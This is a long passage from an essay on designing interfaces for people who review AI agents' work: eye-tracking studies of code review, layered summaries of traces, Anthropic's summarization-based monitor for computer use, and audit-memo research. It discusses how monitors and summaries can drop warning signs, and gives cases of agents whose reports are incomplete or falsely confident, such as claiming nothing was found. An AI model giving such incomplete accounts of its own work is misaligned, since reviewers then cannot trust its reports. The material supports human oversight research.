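In *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement*, an early study, Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues asked five graduate students to find one defect in each of six programs, none longer than 23 lines. The students usually skimmed the whole program before concentrating on particular parts, and looked at 72.8% of the lines in the first 30% of the time. Those who cut the skim short tended to take longer to find the defect. Five students provide only weak evidence, but in *Analyzing and Interpreting Eye Movements in C++*, Hauser, Grabinger and colleagues (2024) studied 34 people reviewing programs of up to 50 lines and found that both experts and novices also began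 with a quick scan before examining the code more closely.

An interface that opens with a summary and lets people drill down resembles this habit, except that the summary replaces the skim. A person who skims 20 lines of code sees all of them and forms their own suspicions. Nobody can skim ten million words of trace, so the reviewer starts with whatever suspicions the summary raises.

Eye tracking also reveals a gap between what reviewers say they do and what they do. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recruited 32 practitioners from 20 software organizations to review four Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages carried a label attributing them to an AI tool, along with the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage had the label for some participants and not for others, so the researchers could separate the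 effect of the label from that of the code.

Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The increase was negligible for very short passages but reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a complex 25-line passage. Many said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. But the length of their saccades did not change, and the researchers treat short saccades as a sign of close reading, so by this measure the participants did not read the labelled code in finer detail. Saccade length is only an indirect measure of care, however, and the study did not count the faults people found, so the extra time may have been useful in ways it could not detect.

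Fourteen of the 32 reviewers used the prompt in the label, and several looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to check whether the tool had done what the user asked. An interface for traces could make the same comparison easy by keeping the user's instruction next to the result.

Agents also supply material that can draw attention away from the work itself. Khojah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written the code. For an agent's work, that shift is reasonable if the tests ran and covered the change, but risky if the reviewer is looking at the agent's statement that all tests passed.

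### Comments that arrive first

A list of possible problems can steer a reviewer even more directly. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, gave 29 developers small programs with planted issues ranging from duplicated code to logical errors. The developers completed 72 reviews. They did a third of them with no earlier review to start from, a third starting from a review by GPT-4, and a third starting from a review that listed every planted issue and that they believed a machine had written.

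The GPT-4 reviews identified 42% of the planted issues on average. Reviewers who started from them identified a median of 50%, the same as reviewers who started from scratch. The first group kept 89% of GPT-4's remarks, spent time checking them, and added few of the planted issues that GPT-4 had missed. In one program, GPT-4 missed a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of base 16. The first group's final reviews were longer and listed more issues in total, but the additional ones were mostly minor.

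Reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments also tended to comment on the same lines as one another. Together they covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for reviewers who started from scratch, although a single review covered about as many lines in either condition. If both reviewers on a team started from machine comments, the second would be less likely to catch what the first one missed.

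GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would find more than 42% of such issues. When reviewers had the complete list, they kept nearly all of it and missed almost none of the issues the researchers had planted. So the better the comments are, the less reviewers miss by looking only where the comments point. But reviewers could not tell how complete their list was. They were about as confident with the incomplete list as with the complete one or none at all, and neither list saved them time.

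Other evidence limits how far this result applies. Fregnan and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which reviewers saw one existing comment about a bug. The comment reminded them of a kind of bug they did not usually look for, and it did not make them overlook other kinds. One comment may remind reviewers what to look for, while a full review may give them the impression that someone has already done the search. Developers are also selective about machine suggestions. In the projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, they adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. But a reviewer who rejects a comment may still have spent time on the line it pointed to.

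The summary of an agent's run and any warning beside a step are comments of this kind. Tools that rank the parts most in need of attention, like the one built at Meta and described in *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026), will also influence what people leave unread. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the machine's review only after the reviewer has submitted their own comments. That protects independent judgment in code review, but it is harder to do with a long trace, because the reviewer needs some guide to begin.

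### Logging what reviewers open

Studies of code can suggest what to expect, but a team still has to find out how its own reviewers use its own interface. Levels of detail make this easier. On one long page, software can record only how far someone scrolled, whereas a closed section stays closed until the reviewer chooses to open it. A basic log takes six steps to set up and use:

1. Give every item that a reviewer can open a permanent identifier, including summary statements, steps, screenshots and pages of the original record. Store its level of detail, its length, its position on the screen and whether the interface opened it automatically.
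2. Record when the reviewer opens or closes an item and when scrolling moves it on or off the screen. The software that Fregnan and colleagues used noted whether each file was fully visible, partly visible or out of view. Also record when the reviewer switches to another window or stops using the mouse and keyboard.
3. Record each decision, its time, and how many decisions the same person had already made in that session. Without this count, the team cannot look for a decline like the one in the permission-prompt experiment.
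4. For each item, calculate the share of reviewers who opened it before deciding and how long it was visible. Compare that time with the length of the text. At 250 words a minute, a 500-word tool result takes two minutes to read, so a reviewer who had it open for four seconds can only have glanced at it.
5. Ask a few volunteers to do some reviews with gaze recording. GazeAide, an open-source tool that Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues (2026), in *GAZEAIDE*, describe, uses an ordinary webcam to estimate which parts of the code a developer looks at and for how long. Then replay the recording to the volunteers and ask what they were doing, as Hauser and colleagues did.
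6. Tell reviewers what the log records, and do not use it to rate them. People who know that a manager counts opened steps have a reason to open steps they do not read.

Suppose the log for the invented aquarium run shows that the summary was on screen for 15 seconds and the step list for 6 before the user accepted the answer. The step list has 21 words, so 6 seconds is enough to read it. But the log would be the same whether the user read that the youth price was an estimate and decided it was good enough, skipped that line, or was looking at their phone.

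Unopened items are just as ambiguous. A user may check the shopping cart in their own browser, but the interface records only that they didn't open the agent's log. Click data also can't show interest in something the interface doesn't contain. If no level mentions that the agent assumed the family lived outside Washington State, nobody can click on that assumption, and the team can't tell whether anyone wanted to know about it.

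The current layout also affects which items reviewers open. They may open the top item most often because it is at the top. If the team takes this as evidence that the item is important and keeps it there, the next month's log will look like confirmation. Randomizing the order for some reviewers lets the team separate the effect of position from interest in the item.

Even a perfect record of attention would not show whether reviewers catch errors. Rahman and colleagues found that files that later needed a bug fix had been slightly more likely than other files to receive comments during review. The reviewers may have correctly sensed that those files were risky and still missed the fault. The team has to know where the errors are to distinguish those that reviewers never saw from those they saw and accepted, which is why the permission-prompt experiment planted one.

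## Cutting a trace into levels

The evidence from permission prompts, plans and code review favors units of work larger than one step and much smaller than a whole run. Software records a trace as one long sequence without such units, so someone has to decide where one piece of work ends and the next begins, and make sure that each piece still leads back to the original text.

### The procedure

The aquarium run is short enough to show the whole procedure. Here it is as ten invented steps, in three groups:

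| Step | Original record | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the ticket page | A. Ticket prices |
| 2 | Page text: adult ticket, $40 | A |
| 3 | Scrolls down; no youth price | A |
| 4 | Opens the visitor information page; no youth price | A |
| 5 | Raw reasoning: use $30 for the child as an estimate | A |
| 6 | Opens the membership page | B. Membership price |
| 7 | Page text: family membership, $249 | B |
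| 8 | Runs 4 × (2 × 40 + 30) − 249 | C. Calculation and answer |
| 9 | Result: 191 | C |
| 10 | Final message to the user | C |

1. Split the trace into numbered steps. Software can do this without a model by starting a new step at each tool call, result or block of reasoning. Each number stays with its text permanently, along with a note of who wrote that text.
2. Group neighboring steps. A group can have a fixed size or follow the agent's plan, or a model can choose the boundaries. If sub-agents worked at the same time, separate their steps first, because the log may interleave them. A model that does the grouping should return only numbers, such as "A: 1–5". It then has no chance to alter the text.
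3. Label each group with a few words about the work in it.
4. Summarize each group from the original steps, and attach a step number to every statement. For group A, this could be "Adult ticket $40 (step 2). Youth price not found; estimated at $30 (step 5)."
5. Turn the numbers into source links. Software can check that every step belongs to exactly one group and that every cited step exists. It cannot tell so easily whether the step supports the statement.
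6. If there are still too many groups to read, group and summarize the summaries in the same way, and carry the step numbers upward.

### ReTrace keeps the original words

*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that applies nearly this procedure to raw reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, one of the few models whose developer reveals the complete reasoning text. Software splits the text at every line break and numbers the lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro then sorts the lines into four phases: defining the problem, reaching a first solution, checking and refining it, and settling on an answer. Each phase has narrower categories, such as "Rephrase" and "Try Alternative". The scheme comes from earlier research by Marjanović and colleagues on how DeepSeek-R1 reasons.

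Gemini can group only consecutive lines. It returns line numbers, labels and short summaries, and software uses the numbers to put the original lines back. The labels and summaries can therefore mislead a reader at the upper levels, but the lowest level shows the original text unchanged.

One of the paper's examples shows why that protection is useful. Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give twice as much, and the question is how much more she needs. DeepSeek-R1 finds the right answer, $5, in the second phase. It then repeats the sum, rereads the question and solves an equation, getting $5 each time. Gemini labelled two of these checks "Correction", which ReTrace defines as fixing assumptions or calculations. But there was nothing to fix, and the scheme has another category, "Re-examine", for checking earlier work without making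 progress. A reader who saw only the labels would think DeepSeek-R1 had made a mistake and repaired it.

ReTrace's software checks the format of Gemini's response but doesn't catch a wrong label in the right format. People who tried the tool still found the grouped reasoning easier to work with than the raw text.

Some of the design would have to change for an agent's trace. Line breaks divide the work unevenly. In the wallet problem, "Parents give $15" and "Grandparents give $30" are separate steps, while a dense paragraph would count as a single step. Tool calls make better boundaries. The four phases also occur once each, in order, but an agent may explore, act and check dozens of times in a run.

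### Anthropic's summaries of summaries

A single click on a website can be harmless, but thousands of repetitions by an agent can be part of a fraud. Anthropic faced this problem in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A user who asked Claude to click a button might be testing a website or running a click farm to cheat advertisers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a two-stage method for detecting such patterns.

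In the first stage, a model summarizes each interaction, meaning one input to Claude and its output, in a few hundred tokens. The original can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The summary covers what the user wanted, any real-world effects, and details such as the languages used.

In the second stage, a model reads many of these summaries together, usually from one user. It writes a report on the kinds of use and the possible harms, and cites representative interactions. It also assigns a category of harm to help the team choose which reports a person should read. Anthropic told the model to flag obvious harms even if the instructions did not describe them, and the system flagged one such harm, attempts to buy components for explosives.

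The human reviewer starts with the report and opens the underlying interactions only if the report appears to show a violation. The reviewer then reads the cited interactions to check the report's claims, along with a random sample that can include interactions the model did not cite. If the model mistakes a click farm for ordinary website testing, the report gives the reviewer no reason to look further, although Anthropic also runs separate classifiers on individual prompts.

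The second stage reads only the first-stage summaries, so it cannot recover anything they left out. Anthropic's raters judged more than 95% of the first-stage summaries accurate and complete enough for the purpose.

Summarizing the summaries can also reveal something that no single group shows. In a long shopping task, one estimated price may look minor, but a higher-level summary could include the fact that the agent estimated seven, which might change the reviewer's decision to accept the work.

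ReTrace puts every line in a group, so a reader can start at the top level and reach any line by opening groups, while Anthropic's report links only to examples. ReTrace's complete coverage is safer for a reviewer who has to decide whether to accept one agent's work, and citations can be added as shortcuts.

### Grouping by conversation, time or task

Three tools from 2026 divide a trace into groups in different ways. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) organizes a run by conversation. It helps developers find faults in the software that runs an agent. One column shows the prompts this software sends to the model and the responses it receives, and another shows its tool calls and their outputs. A model condenses each message to one sentence, and the developer can open the full message.

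Two columns make it easier to see whether a wrong number came from a tool or from the model. But they don't reduce the number of entries, so a run with 1,000 of these cycles still has 4,000 one-sentence summaries. The summarizing model also receives the preceding message and an instruction to report only what has changed. This keeps the instructions that agents' prompts repeat out of the summaries, but it could also hide a lasting assumption. For example, once the $30 estimate is in the conversation, it is no longer a change, so later summaries can omit it.

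*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for watching several agents at once. Its overview is a timeline of how long the agent spent on each activity, shown beside a feed of events, a terminal view and a detailed debugging log. A timeline makes it easy to spot an agent that has spent three hours on a ten-minute job. It is less useful for finding a bad decision, because an agent can settle on $30 in a second and then wait much longer for a page to load.

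*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) groups the trace by task. Its tool, VibeTrace, gives each user request its own tab and each subtask or sub-agent its own card. A card contains a diagram of the agent's actions, with failures in red, and totals for time, tokens and money. Yan and colleagues based the diagrams on logged actions because the 12 experienced users they interviewed doubted summaries written by agents. This makes the cards more reliable, but because an estimate is not a failed action, the diagram would include the model call in which the agent chose $30 without marking it as unusual.

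Task groups are probably the best starting point when a reviewer is deciding whether to accept finished work, because the reviewer can compare each group with part of the original request. They also keep parallel sub-agents apart, which matters in a run like the research project with 79 sub-agent deployments. Conversation groups suit a search for the source of an error, and a timeline suits a run still in progress. A team can use more than one of these groupings on the same record if every step has a permanent number, since each grouping is then just a list of step numbers.

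### How many levels to build

Suppose a trace has 1,000 steps and one of them contains an error. Summarizing every ten steps gives 100 summaries, and summarizing every ten of those gives ten at the top level. The reader reads the ten top summaries, opens one, reads the ten summaries inside it, opens one of those and reads its ten steps. The reader has then read 30 items instead of 1,000. In general, if each group has *b* members and the reader chooses from a list *L* times, the reader can reach any of *b*<sup>*L*</sup> steps by reading *b* × *L* items.

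The reader opens the right group only if its summary contains some warning sign, such as the word "estimated". If each of the two summary layers keeps the sign with probability 0.9, the chance that both do is

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

So in 19% of such runs, a reader who follows the summaries does not reach the error. The table shows the results for other group sizes, again with an illustrative 0.9 for every layer.

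| Members per group | Summary layers | Items to read | Chance that the summaries lead to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 0 | 1,000 | No summaries needed |
| 32 | 1 | 64 | 90% |
| 10 | 2 | 30 | 81% |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 66% |
| 2 | 9 | 20 | 39% |

With groups of four instead of ten, a reviewer reads ten fewer items but is 15 percentage points less likely to find the error. Groups of two require as much reading as groups of four. On these numbers, a few wide levels are better than many narrow ones, although people may read the end of a 32-item list less carefully than the beginning.

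The model assumes that the reader notices every sign and never opens the wrong group. If the reader overlooks one sign in five at each summary layer, the chance of reaching the error falls to (0.9 × 0.8)², or 52%. Opening a wrong group at the top can add another 20 items each time. The count also treats all items as equally long, although one original step may be an entire web page.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the second layer keeps 90% of the signs that passed the first. The actual share may be lower, because each top summary covers 100 steps, or higher, because a sign obvious enough for one summary is likely to be obvious enough for the next. The calculation also assumes that the error leaves only one sign. If it leaves two independent signs in different parts of the trace, each with an 81% chance of reaching the top, the chance that at least one does is 96%.

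A designer can avoid some of the loss. When the log records a failed command, software can mark every group that contains it, even if no model mentions the failure. For less obvious problems, a model can write the top summary from the original steps and link each statement directly to its source. The reader can then skip the middle layer, so only one summary has to include the sign of a problem. Anthropic's pipeline could not work this way because its model could review only one full interaction at a time.

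### Errors that grouping creates

The arithmetic also depends on the whole error being inside one group. Suppose the boundary in the aquarium run fell between steps 4 and 5. The first summary might be "Opened the ticket pages and found the adult price, $40", and the second "Calculated the savings from ticket prices of $40 and $30 and a $249 membership". Both are accurate, but the failed search for a youth price is in the first group and the $30 is in the second, so a reader has to connect them to see that the agent guessed.

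Adding the last two steps of the previous group to each summary's input would solve this case. With groups of ten, the summarizing model would have a fifth more text to read. This overlap does little for errors whose consequences appear much later, such as the root errors in *LongRCA Bench*, which typically came about 50 steps before the end of the run. For these, software can link an important number in the answer to the step where it first appeared, whatever group that step is in.

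A short, decisive step can also disappear inside a long group. If an agent edits 39 files and deletes a database, the label "Updated the project files" covers nearly all of the work but omits the deletion. On ReTrace's timeline, the width of each phase depends on its number of lines, and Felder and colleagues acknowledge that short but important phases may be easy to overlook or hard to click. Some summaries can't include the decisive detail because the model writing them never receives it. According to Qwen's *Tool-Use Summaries*, the coding agent Qwen Code gives each batch of tool calls a label of about 30 characters. The model that writes the label receives at most 300 characters of each result, so an error message after the cutoff cannot affect it.

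Deletions, payments and sent messages should each have their own entry at every level of detail, however brief the action. Software can often recognize these actions by their type in the log.

ReTrace's other view has the opposite fault from its timeline. It opens with equal boxes for the four phases, although checking took up 88% of the lines in one of the study's traces. Felder and colleagues warn that equal boxes may distort a reader's sense of how important each phase is. Each box also shows its number of steps. This is a reasonable compromise because every entry stays large enough to read and the reader can see how much work it covers, although neither size nor step count shows which entry matters most.

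### What the summaries cost

Each summary requires another model call, but most of the cost comes from the lowest layer of summaries. If a trace has 1,000 steps of 500 tokens each, the model has to read 500,000 tokens to write that layer. If the layer consists of 100 summaries of 50 tokens each, the model reads only 5,000 tokens to write the next one. Adding a higher layer therefore costs little, but it creates another chance to lose a warning sign.

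An agent usually reads far more text while working than a model reads to summarize its trace. If the agent's software resends the whole history at every step, the agent processes 500 tokens at the first step, 1,000 at the second and 500,000 at the last, for a total of about 250 million. Reading the trace once more to summarize it adds about 0.2%. Even if repeated text cost a tenth of the normal price, summarizing would add about 2% to the agent's reading bill, and a smaller model could write the summaries for less.

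In AgentGUI, an automated manager that checked agents' transcripts and files used at most 1% of all tokens in the experiment. This is only a rough guide to how many tokens summarizing would use, because the manager audited the work rather than summarizing it, and did so only when an agent had left the task unfinished.

Claude Code limits the cost of status updates by using a model for only some of them. Anthropic's *Agent view* describes a screen with one status line for each background session. While an agent is working, its line can change every 15 seconds, using the agent's own recent output and no extra model call. A small model writes a new line when the agent's turn ends and every few minutes during a long turn, and Anthropic bills each of these as a short request. At one request every four minutes, an hour-long turn would need about 15, and 20 agents working in parallel for that hour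 would need about 300.

The free updates are the weakest evidence because they are self-reports. The nearest published figure for the cost of the billed ones is old and covers different work. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* said that Claude Code's background jobs, including summaries of earlier conversations, typically cost less than $0.04 per session.

Summaries can also slow an agent down. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) said in 2026 that Claude Code had stopped showing the model's reasoning because most people did not look at it. It then no longer needed to summarize the reasoning, which reduced the delay. Qwen Code instead writes its labels while the main model works on the next turn, so the user does not notice the extra second each one takes.

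## What the top level should say

Once a trace is grouped, someone still has to write the few lines a reviewer reads first. These lines can describe how the agent worked, give its answer with evidence, or compare the result with what the user asked for. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made a summary of each kind and measured how often people noticed that the agent's answer was wrong.

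### The aquarium run in three forms

Their Flowchart design shows the process. It is a diagram of the agent's main actions in order, and clicking on some of the boxes opens a screenshot. The invented aquarium run could look like this:

> Find ticket prices → Find membership price → Calculate cost of four visits → Subtract → You save $191

Each box is a sensible thing to do, and the guess about the child's ticket is hidden in the first one.

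The Citation design gives the answer in a short text, with a brief account of the process. Underlined phrases open the screenshots that support them. Step numbers can take the place of the underlining here:

> Day tickets for four visits would cost $440 (step 8). A family membership costs $249 (step 7), so you save $191 (step 9). Adult tickets cost $40 each (step 2).

Every sentence matches the trace and has a source, but the source for the $440 is the agent's own calculation, which includes the estimated $30.

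The Specification design is a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The requirements are what must be true for the answer to be correct, and someone can write them before the run starts. The assumptions are choices that affect the answer but are hard to predict.

| Requirement | Status | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an adult ticket | Found: $40 | Step 2 |
| Price for the five-year-old | Not found; estimated at $30 | Steps 3–5 |
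| Price for the two-year-old | Not found; counted as free | No step |
| Price of an annual pass | Found: $249 | Step 7 |
| Savings over four visits | Calculated: $191 | Steps 8–9 |

The assumptions would go below the table: the family lives outside Washington State, tickets cost $40 on all four days, and one family membership covers everyone.

Filling in the checklist uncovers a second gap. The agent left the two-year-old out of the calculation, which happens to be right, but none of the ten steps mentions that young children enter free. A reviewer reading either of the other two summaries would have no reason to ask about the younger child.

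### Twelve reviewers and nine answers

The second study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. Eight of them had also taken part in the formative study. The researchers asked them to imagine that they had given the agent a task and were coming back to a finished run. Each participant used all three designs in random order, with three tasks per design. The agent's answer was wrong in two of the three tasks. Participants judged each answer correct or incorrect, or chose "insufficient information". The full Magentic-UI display was always available next to the summary.

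The researchers made the summaries by hand from real runs with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They followed the agent's account even where it was false, so if the trace reported that the agent had met a requirement, the checklist showed it as met. The designs therefore had the advantage of a careful human writer but could still repeat the agent's mistakes.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification | Magentic-UI display |
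|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict when the agent was wrong | 39% | 52% | 65% | Not tested alone |
| Correct verdict when the agent was right | 92% | 83% | 100% | Not tested alone |
| Average time per task | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes | Not tested alone |
| Average rank for preference (1 is best) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 | 3.00 |
| Average rank for help with checking | 3.25 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.00 |

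The percentages in the first row are 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23, so the best and worst designs are only six verdicts apart. Each design also had its own tasks, which is a larger problem. With Flowchart, the wrong answers were a list of family-friendly hikes in Yellowstone and a link to an old version of the dog genome. With Specification, both were answers to questions about nearby gyms. If a wrong answer about gyms is easier to spot than a wrong genome link, Specification would have scored higher even if the designs were equally good.

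The scoring also differed between designs. "Insufficient information" counted as a correct verdict for both wrong answers in the Citation design, but for only one of the two in each of the other designs. This may have improved Citation's results, but it does not explain the gap between Flowchart and Specification.

Participants also spent about a third longer on each task with Specification, and the extra time may account for some of its lead. Before each task, they estimated how long it would take by hand. Their estimates for the Specification tasks averaged about seven minutes, less than the time they then spent reviewing the agent's answer, so the agent may not have saved them any time. The comparison is rough because the scale stopped at "10+" and the review time included thinking aloud and filling in the form.

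Preferences varied widely, with five participants liking Specification best and two liking it least. The full Magentic-UI display ranked last in preference, but the eight participants who also ranked the designs by how much they helped with checking put it first on average. They seem to have believed that the detail would help them but still preferred not to read it.

### How a reasonable process persuades

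The participants' reasons for accepting wrong answers are more useful than the scores. Six of the twelve said they accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they could imagine working in a similar way. Another found it logical that the agent started with the website and its directory of people.

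The problem with this reasoning is that a sensible process is mainly evidence of a sensible plan. An agent that looks for the youth price and fails to find it has followed the same plan as one that finds it, so the two runs look alike in a diagram of the main actions.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the reviewer learns. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of the runs with right answers and 85% of those with wrong ones. After seeing a reasonable process, the reviewer should put the chance of a right answer at

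(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.85) = 0.72

The diagram has moved the estimate by two percentage points. Suppose a note such as "price not found, estimated" appears in 5% of the runs with right answers and 50% of those with wrong ones. After reading that note, the reviewer should lower the chance that the answer is right to 19%. As agents get better at planning, even their failed runs will look reasonable, and a description of the process will become even less informative.

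Evidence can have a similar effect. Four participants accepted a wrong answer because the summary offered support for it, and one of them wrote that "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Some did not look at every screenshot when a statement had several. Another participant complained that citations keep the reviewer on pages the agent chose, which makes it hard to check the answer against other sources. The checklist has the same weakness as the cited text, because both lead to those pages.

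### Reviewers who lose the thread

Removing the process altogether would be a mistake, because participants also used it to catch errors. One saw that the agent had never read the individual hiking reviews to check whether the reviewers had children, as the task required. Another became suspicious whenever the agent took an approach they would not have taken.

Some participants had trouble following the agent's work without seeing its process. One complained that in Specification the "context is very torn apart". Another pointed out that an early mistake makes everything after it unreliable, and that such a mistake is hard to recognize in Citation because it can mention the steps in reverse order. To work out what the agent had done, participants turned to the original trace eight times with Specification, four times with Flowchart and twice with Citation.

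Those eight visits may mean that the checklist left out something reviewers needed. They may also have helped it work, if reviewers who could not follow what happened went to look for themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues raise the second possibility as a question for future work. If it is correct, reviewers could catch fewer errors with a checklist that is more comfortable to read.

A reasonable compromise is to lead with the checklist, link every line to the steps behind it, and keep those steps in their original order one level down. The researchers used a similar interface in their later controlled study.

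### Memos in financial auditing

In a financial audit, junior staff examine a client's records and write up their findings for a more senior auditor to review. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the US standard on audit documentation, these write-ups are the basis for reviewing the quality of the work. Auditors can be persuaded by an explanation that only sounds right. According to the Journal of Accountancy, those who judge a manager's explanation by its "reasonableness" may be less likely to look for further evidence.

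*The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees* (Agoglia, Kida and Hanno, 2003) tested whether the form of a memo changes the conclusion its writer reaches. Auditors read a detailed case based on a real client that had suffered fraud, and judged the client's control environment. This is the set of general conditions in a company, such as management's attitude to rules, that make fraud harder or easier. One group wrote a supporting memo, which gave the evidence for their conclusion. Another wrote a balanced memo, which gave the important evidence on both sides. The third wrote a component memo, which gave the positive and negative evidence for each part of the control environment separately.

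The writers of the component memo were the most confident that the company's controls would prevent fraud, even though their memo looks like the most careful of the three. The memo's form also influenced the auditors who reviewed it. The researchers' explanation is that most facts about a company are favorable even when someone is stealing from it, so a memo that covers every part contains mostly good news.

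*The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure on Auditors’ Ability*, a follow-up by Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis, quantifies the effect. Fifty-four auditors read 126 items of evidence about a similar client, and each wrote one of the three memos. They then rated four serious weaknesses from 1 (highly likely to be a problem) to 10 (highly unlikely).

| Memo | Average rating of the weaknesses | Items in the memo | Positive items |
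|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 3.89 | 21.0 | 7.9 |
| Balanced | 3.94 | 27.9 | 14.6 |
| Component | 5.61 | 51.9 | 33.4 |

The average component memo had about 18 items that weren't positive, compared with 13 in each of the other two groups. The component writers had therefore recorded more of the bad news but were less worried by it, apparently because more than 30 favorable items made it seem less serious. Asking for balance did not help either, since the balanced and supporting groups gave almost the same ratings.

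Another 54 auditors, with an average of almost nine years' experience, then each reviewed one memo with the original evidence at hand. Their ratings differed much less between the three memos, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Among those who reviewed component memos, the less experienced half gave the weaknesses an average rating of 5.03, and the more experienced half 3.79. So a rosy memo need not mislead a reviewer who knows the subject and has the evidence. The magazine CFO describes a similar result from an experiment in which 119 audit managers received a colleague's judgment that conflicted with the working papers. The judgment did not significantly sway managers who had no information about the colleague's feelings toward the client's controller.

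The result can be different when the evidence has already been filtered. Ricchiute (1999), in *The effect of audit seniors' decisions on working paper documentation*, studied what auditors put on file after reaching a decision. Sayari (2017) summarizes the two experiments in *Contemporary Issues in Behavioral Auditing*. In the first, 40 audit seniors read evidence about a company and decided whether there was substantial doubt that it could stay in business. They then picked out the sentences they had read from a list that also contained new ones, and documented sentences according to their importance. They were better at recognizing sentences that agreed with their decision, but also more likely to wrongly identify new sentences that agreed with it as ones they had read.

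In the second experiment, what the seniors had recognized and documented influenced 60 audit partners' own decisions. *Evidence, Memory, and Causal Order in a Complex Audit Decision Task* (Ricchiute, 1998) reports that the order in which a senior had arranged the filed evidence also affected the decisions partners made from it.

A summary may change what its reader looks for next. The University of Notre Dame's *To Restate or Not Restate* (2011) reports on a later study by Ricchiute, in which audit partners and managers considered whether a company should correct accounts that their firm had already approved. Those given summarized information looked for evidence that the approval had been right, while those given contracts, invoices and other source documents looked for evidence against it. The auditors had a reason to defend their own firm's opinion, and a person reviewing an agent usually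 has no such reason.

These experiments show what can happen to a reader when a writer leaves unfavorable evidence out of a summary, but not how often a model does so, because people wrote the memos. They suggest two rules for the top level. The first is to base the list of requirements on the user's request and write it before the agent has an answer. A list written afterward can drift toward what the agent managed to do, much as the seniors' files drifted toward their decisions.

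The second is to keep successes from crowding out problems. Most steps in a failed run succeed, just as most facts about a company with a thief in it are favorable. Like the component memo, the Specification design divides the task into parts, so it could produce the same false comfort. It is protected because requirements do not offset one another. Strong controls in one department may partly make up for weak ones elsewhere, but finding the membership price does not make up for a missing youth price. A headline such as "4 of 5 requirements met" would lose that advantage by encouraging the reader to average the results.

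### Four things to state every time

For the aquarium run, a top level that follows these rules could be short:

> You would save about $191 with a family membership. This assumes that you would buy non-resident tickets at $40 on every visit and that one membership covers all four people. I couldn't find the youth ticket price, which I estimated at $30, or the price for a two-year-old, which I counted as free. The result contradicts none of your requirements, and I took no actions that cannot be undone.

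Assumptions come first because a reviewer can often judge them without opening anything, as the family can with an assumption about where it lives. In the study, six participants praised the lists of assumptions and two used them to find errors. One suggested putting the most important first. A simple way to rank them is to work out how much each could change the answer. With adult tickets at $40, the savings are $71 plus four times the youth price. The family would save $71 even if the child entered free, so the guessed youth price affects the amount saved but not the decision to buy. If the summary included this, many reviewers wouldn't need to look up the real price.

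Many assumptions come from a website's layout. Magentic-UI consistently used non-resident prices for the Seattle Aquarium, where visitors must tick a box to claim residency. It consistently treated the family as residents for the Seattle Children's Museum, which shows all its prices on one page. A model that writes the top level can therefore look for boxes and menus the agent left at their defaults.

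The top level should have a separate line for information the agent looked for but did not find, because a failed search can easily turn into a false answer. This happened in two of the six wrong answers in the study. The agent reported that no paintball site in Cologne was within a ten-minute walk of a karting track, when one was. It also reported that no gym near Tompkins Square Park in New York had classes before 7 a.m., when three did. "None found on the four websites checked" would have been accurate and shown the reviewer where to look next. One participant ranked Specification first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two designs conveyed unjustified confidence in the result.

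A contradicted requirement calls for a different response from an unknown one. If the agent did not find a price, the reviewer can search further. But if the family asked for prices from the aquarium's own website and the agent took them from a travel site, the reviewer has to reject the answer or give up the requirement. The study's checklist left the box unticked either way, and participants wanted to know which case applied. The researchers' next design had separate symbols for met, unknown and contradicted requirements. Similarly, US auditors must document relevant information that is inconsistent with their conclusions, as Agoglia and colleagues note in the follow-up.

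The study offers no evidence about actions that cannot be undone, since all nine tasks were questions. The reason to list them is that a reviewer may have only minutes to cancel an order or warn the recipient of a mistaken email, but can correct a wrong savings figure a week later. The line for these actions should appear even when there is nothing to report, because a missing line could also mean that nobody checked. If the family had also asked the agent to buy the membership, the line would be "Paid $249 to the Seattle Aquarium by credit card", and would belong above the savings.

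## Choosing what opens first and how readers move

A reviewer who reads "youth price estimated at $30" may want to see the pages the agent looked at, then return to the same line of the summary. The designer decides how that movement works and which levels are open at first. The opening view matters most because some reviewers never go past it, a pattern found in the formative study of Magentic-UI.

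### Four ways to move between levels

Magentic-UI's banners expand in place. In the aquarium run, a click on "Ticket prices" would open its five steps underneath and push the other two groups down. The surroundings stay in view unless the opened item is long, like the full text of a web page.

An overview can instead sit beside the detail, with the three groups in a narrow panel and the selected steps in a wide one. Both stay visible, but each has less space, and readers have to keep matching places in the two panels.

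Zooming replaces the broad view with a close one. In semantic zooming, the content also changes with the scale, as when an online map adds street names. Each level gets the whole screen, but the reader has to remember the level they just left.

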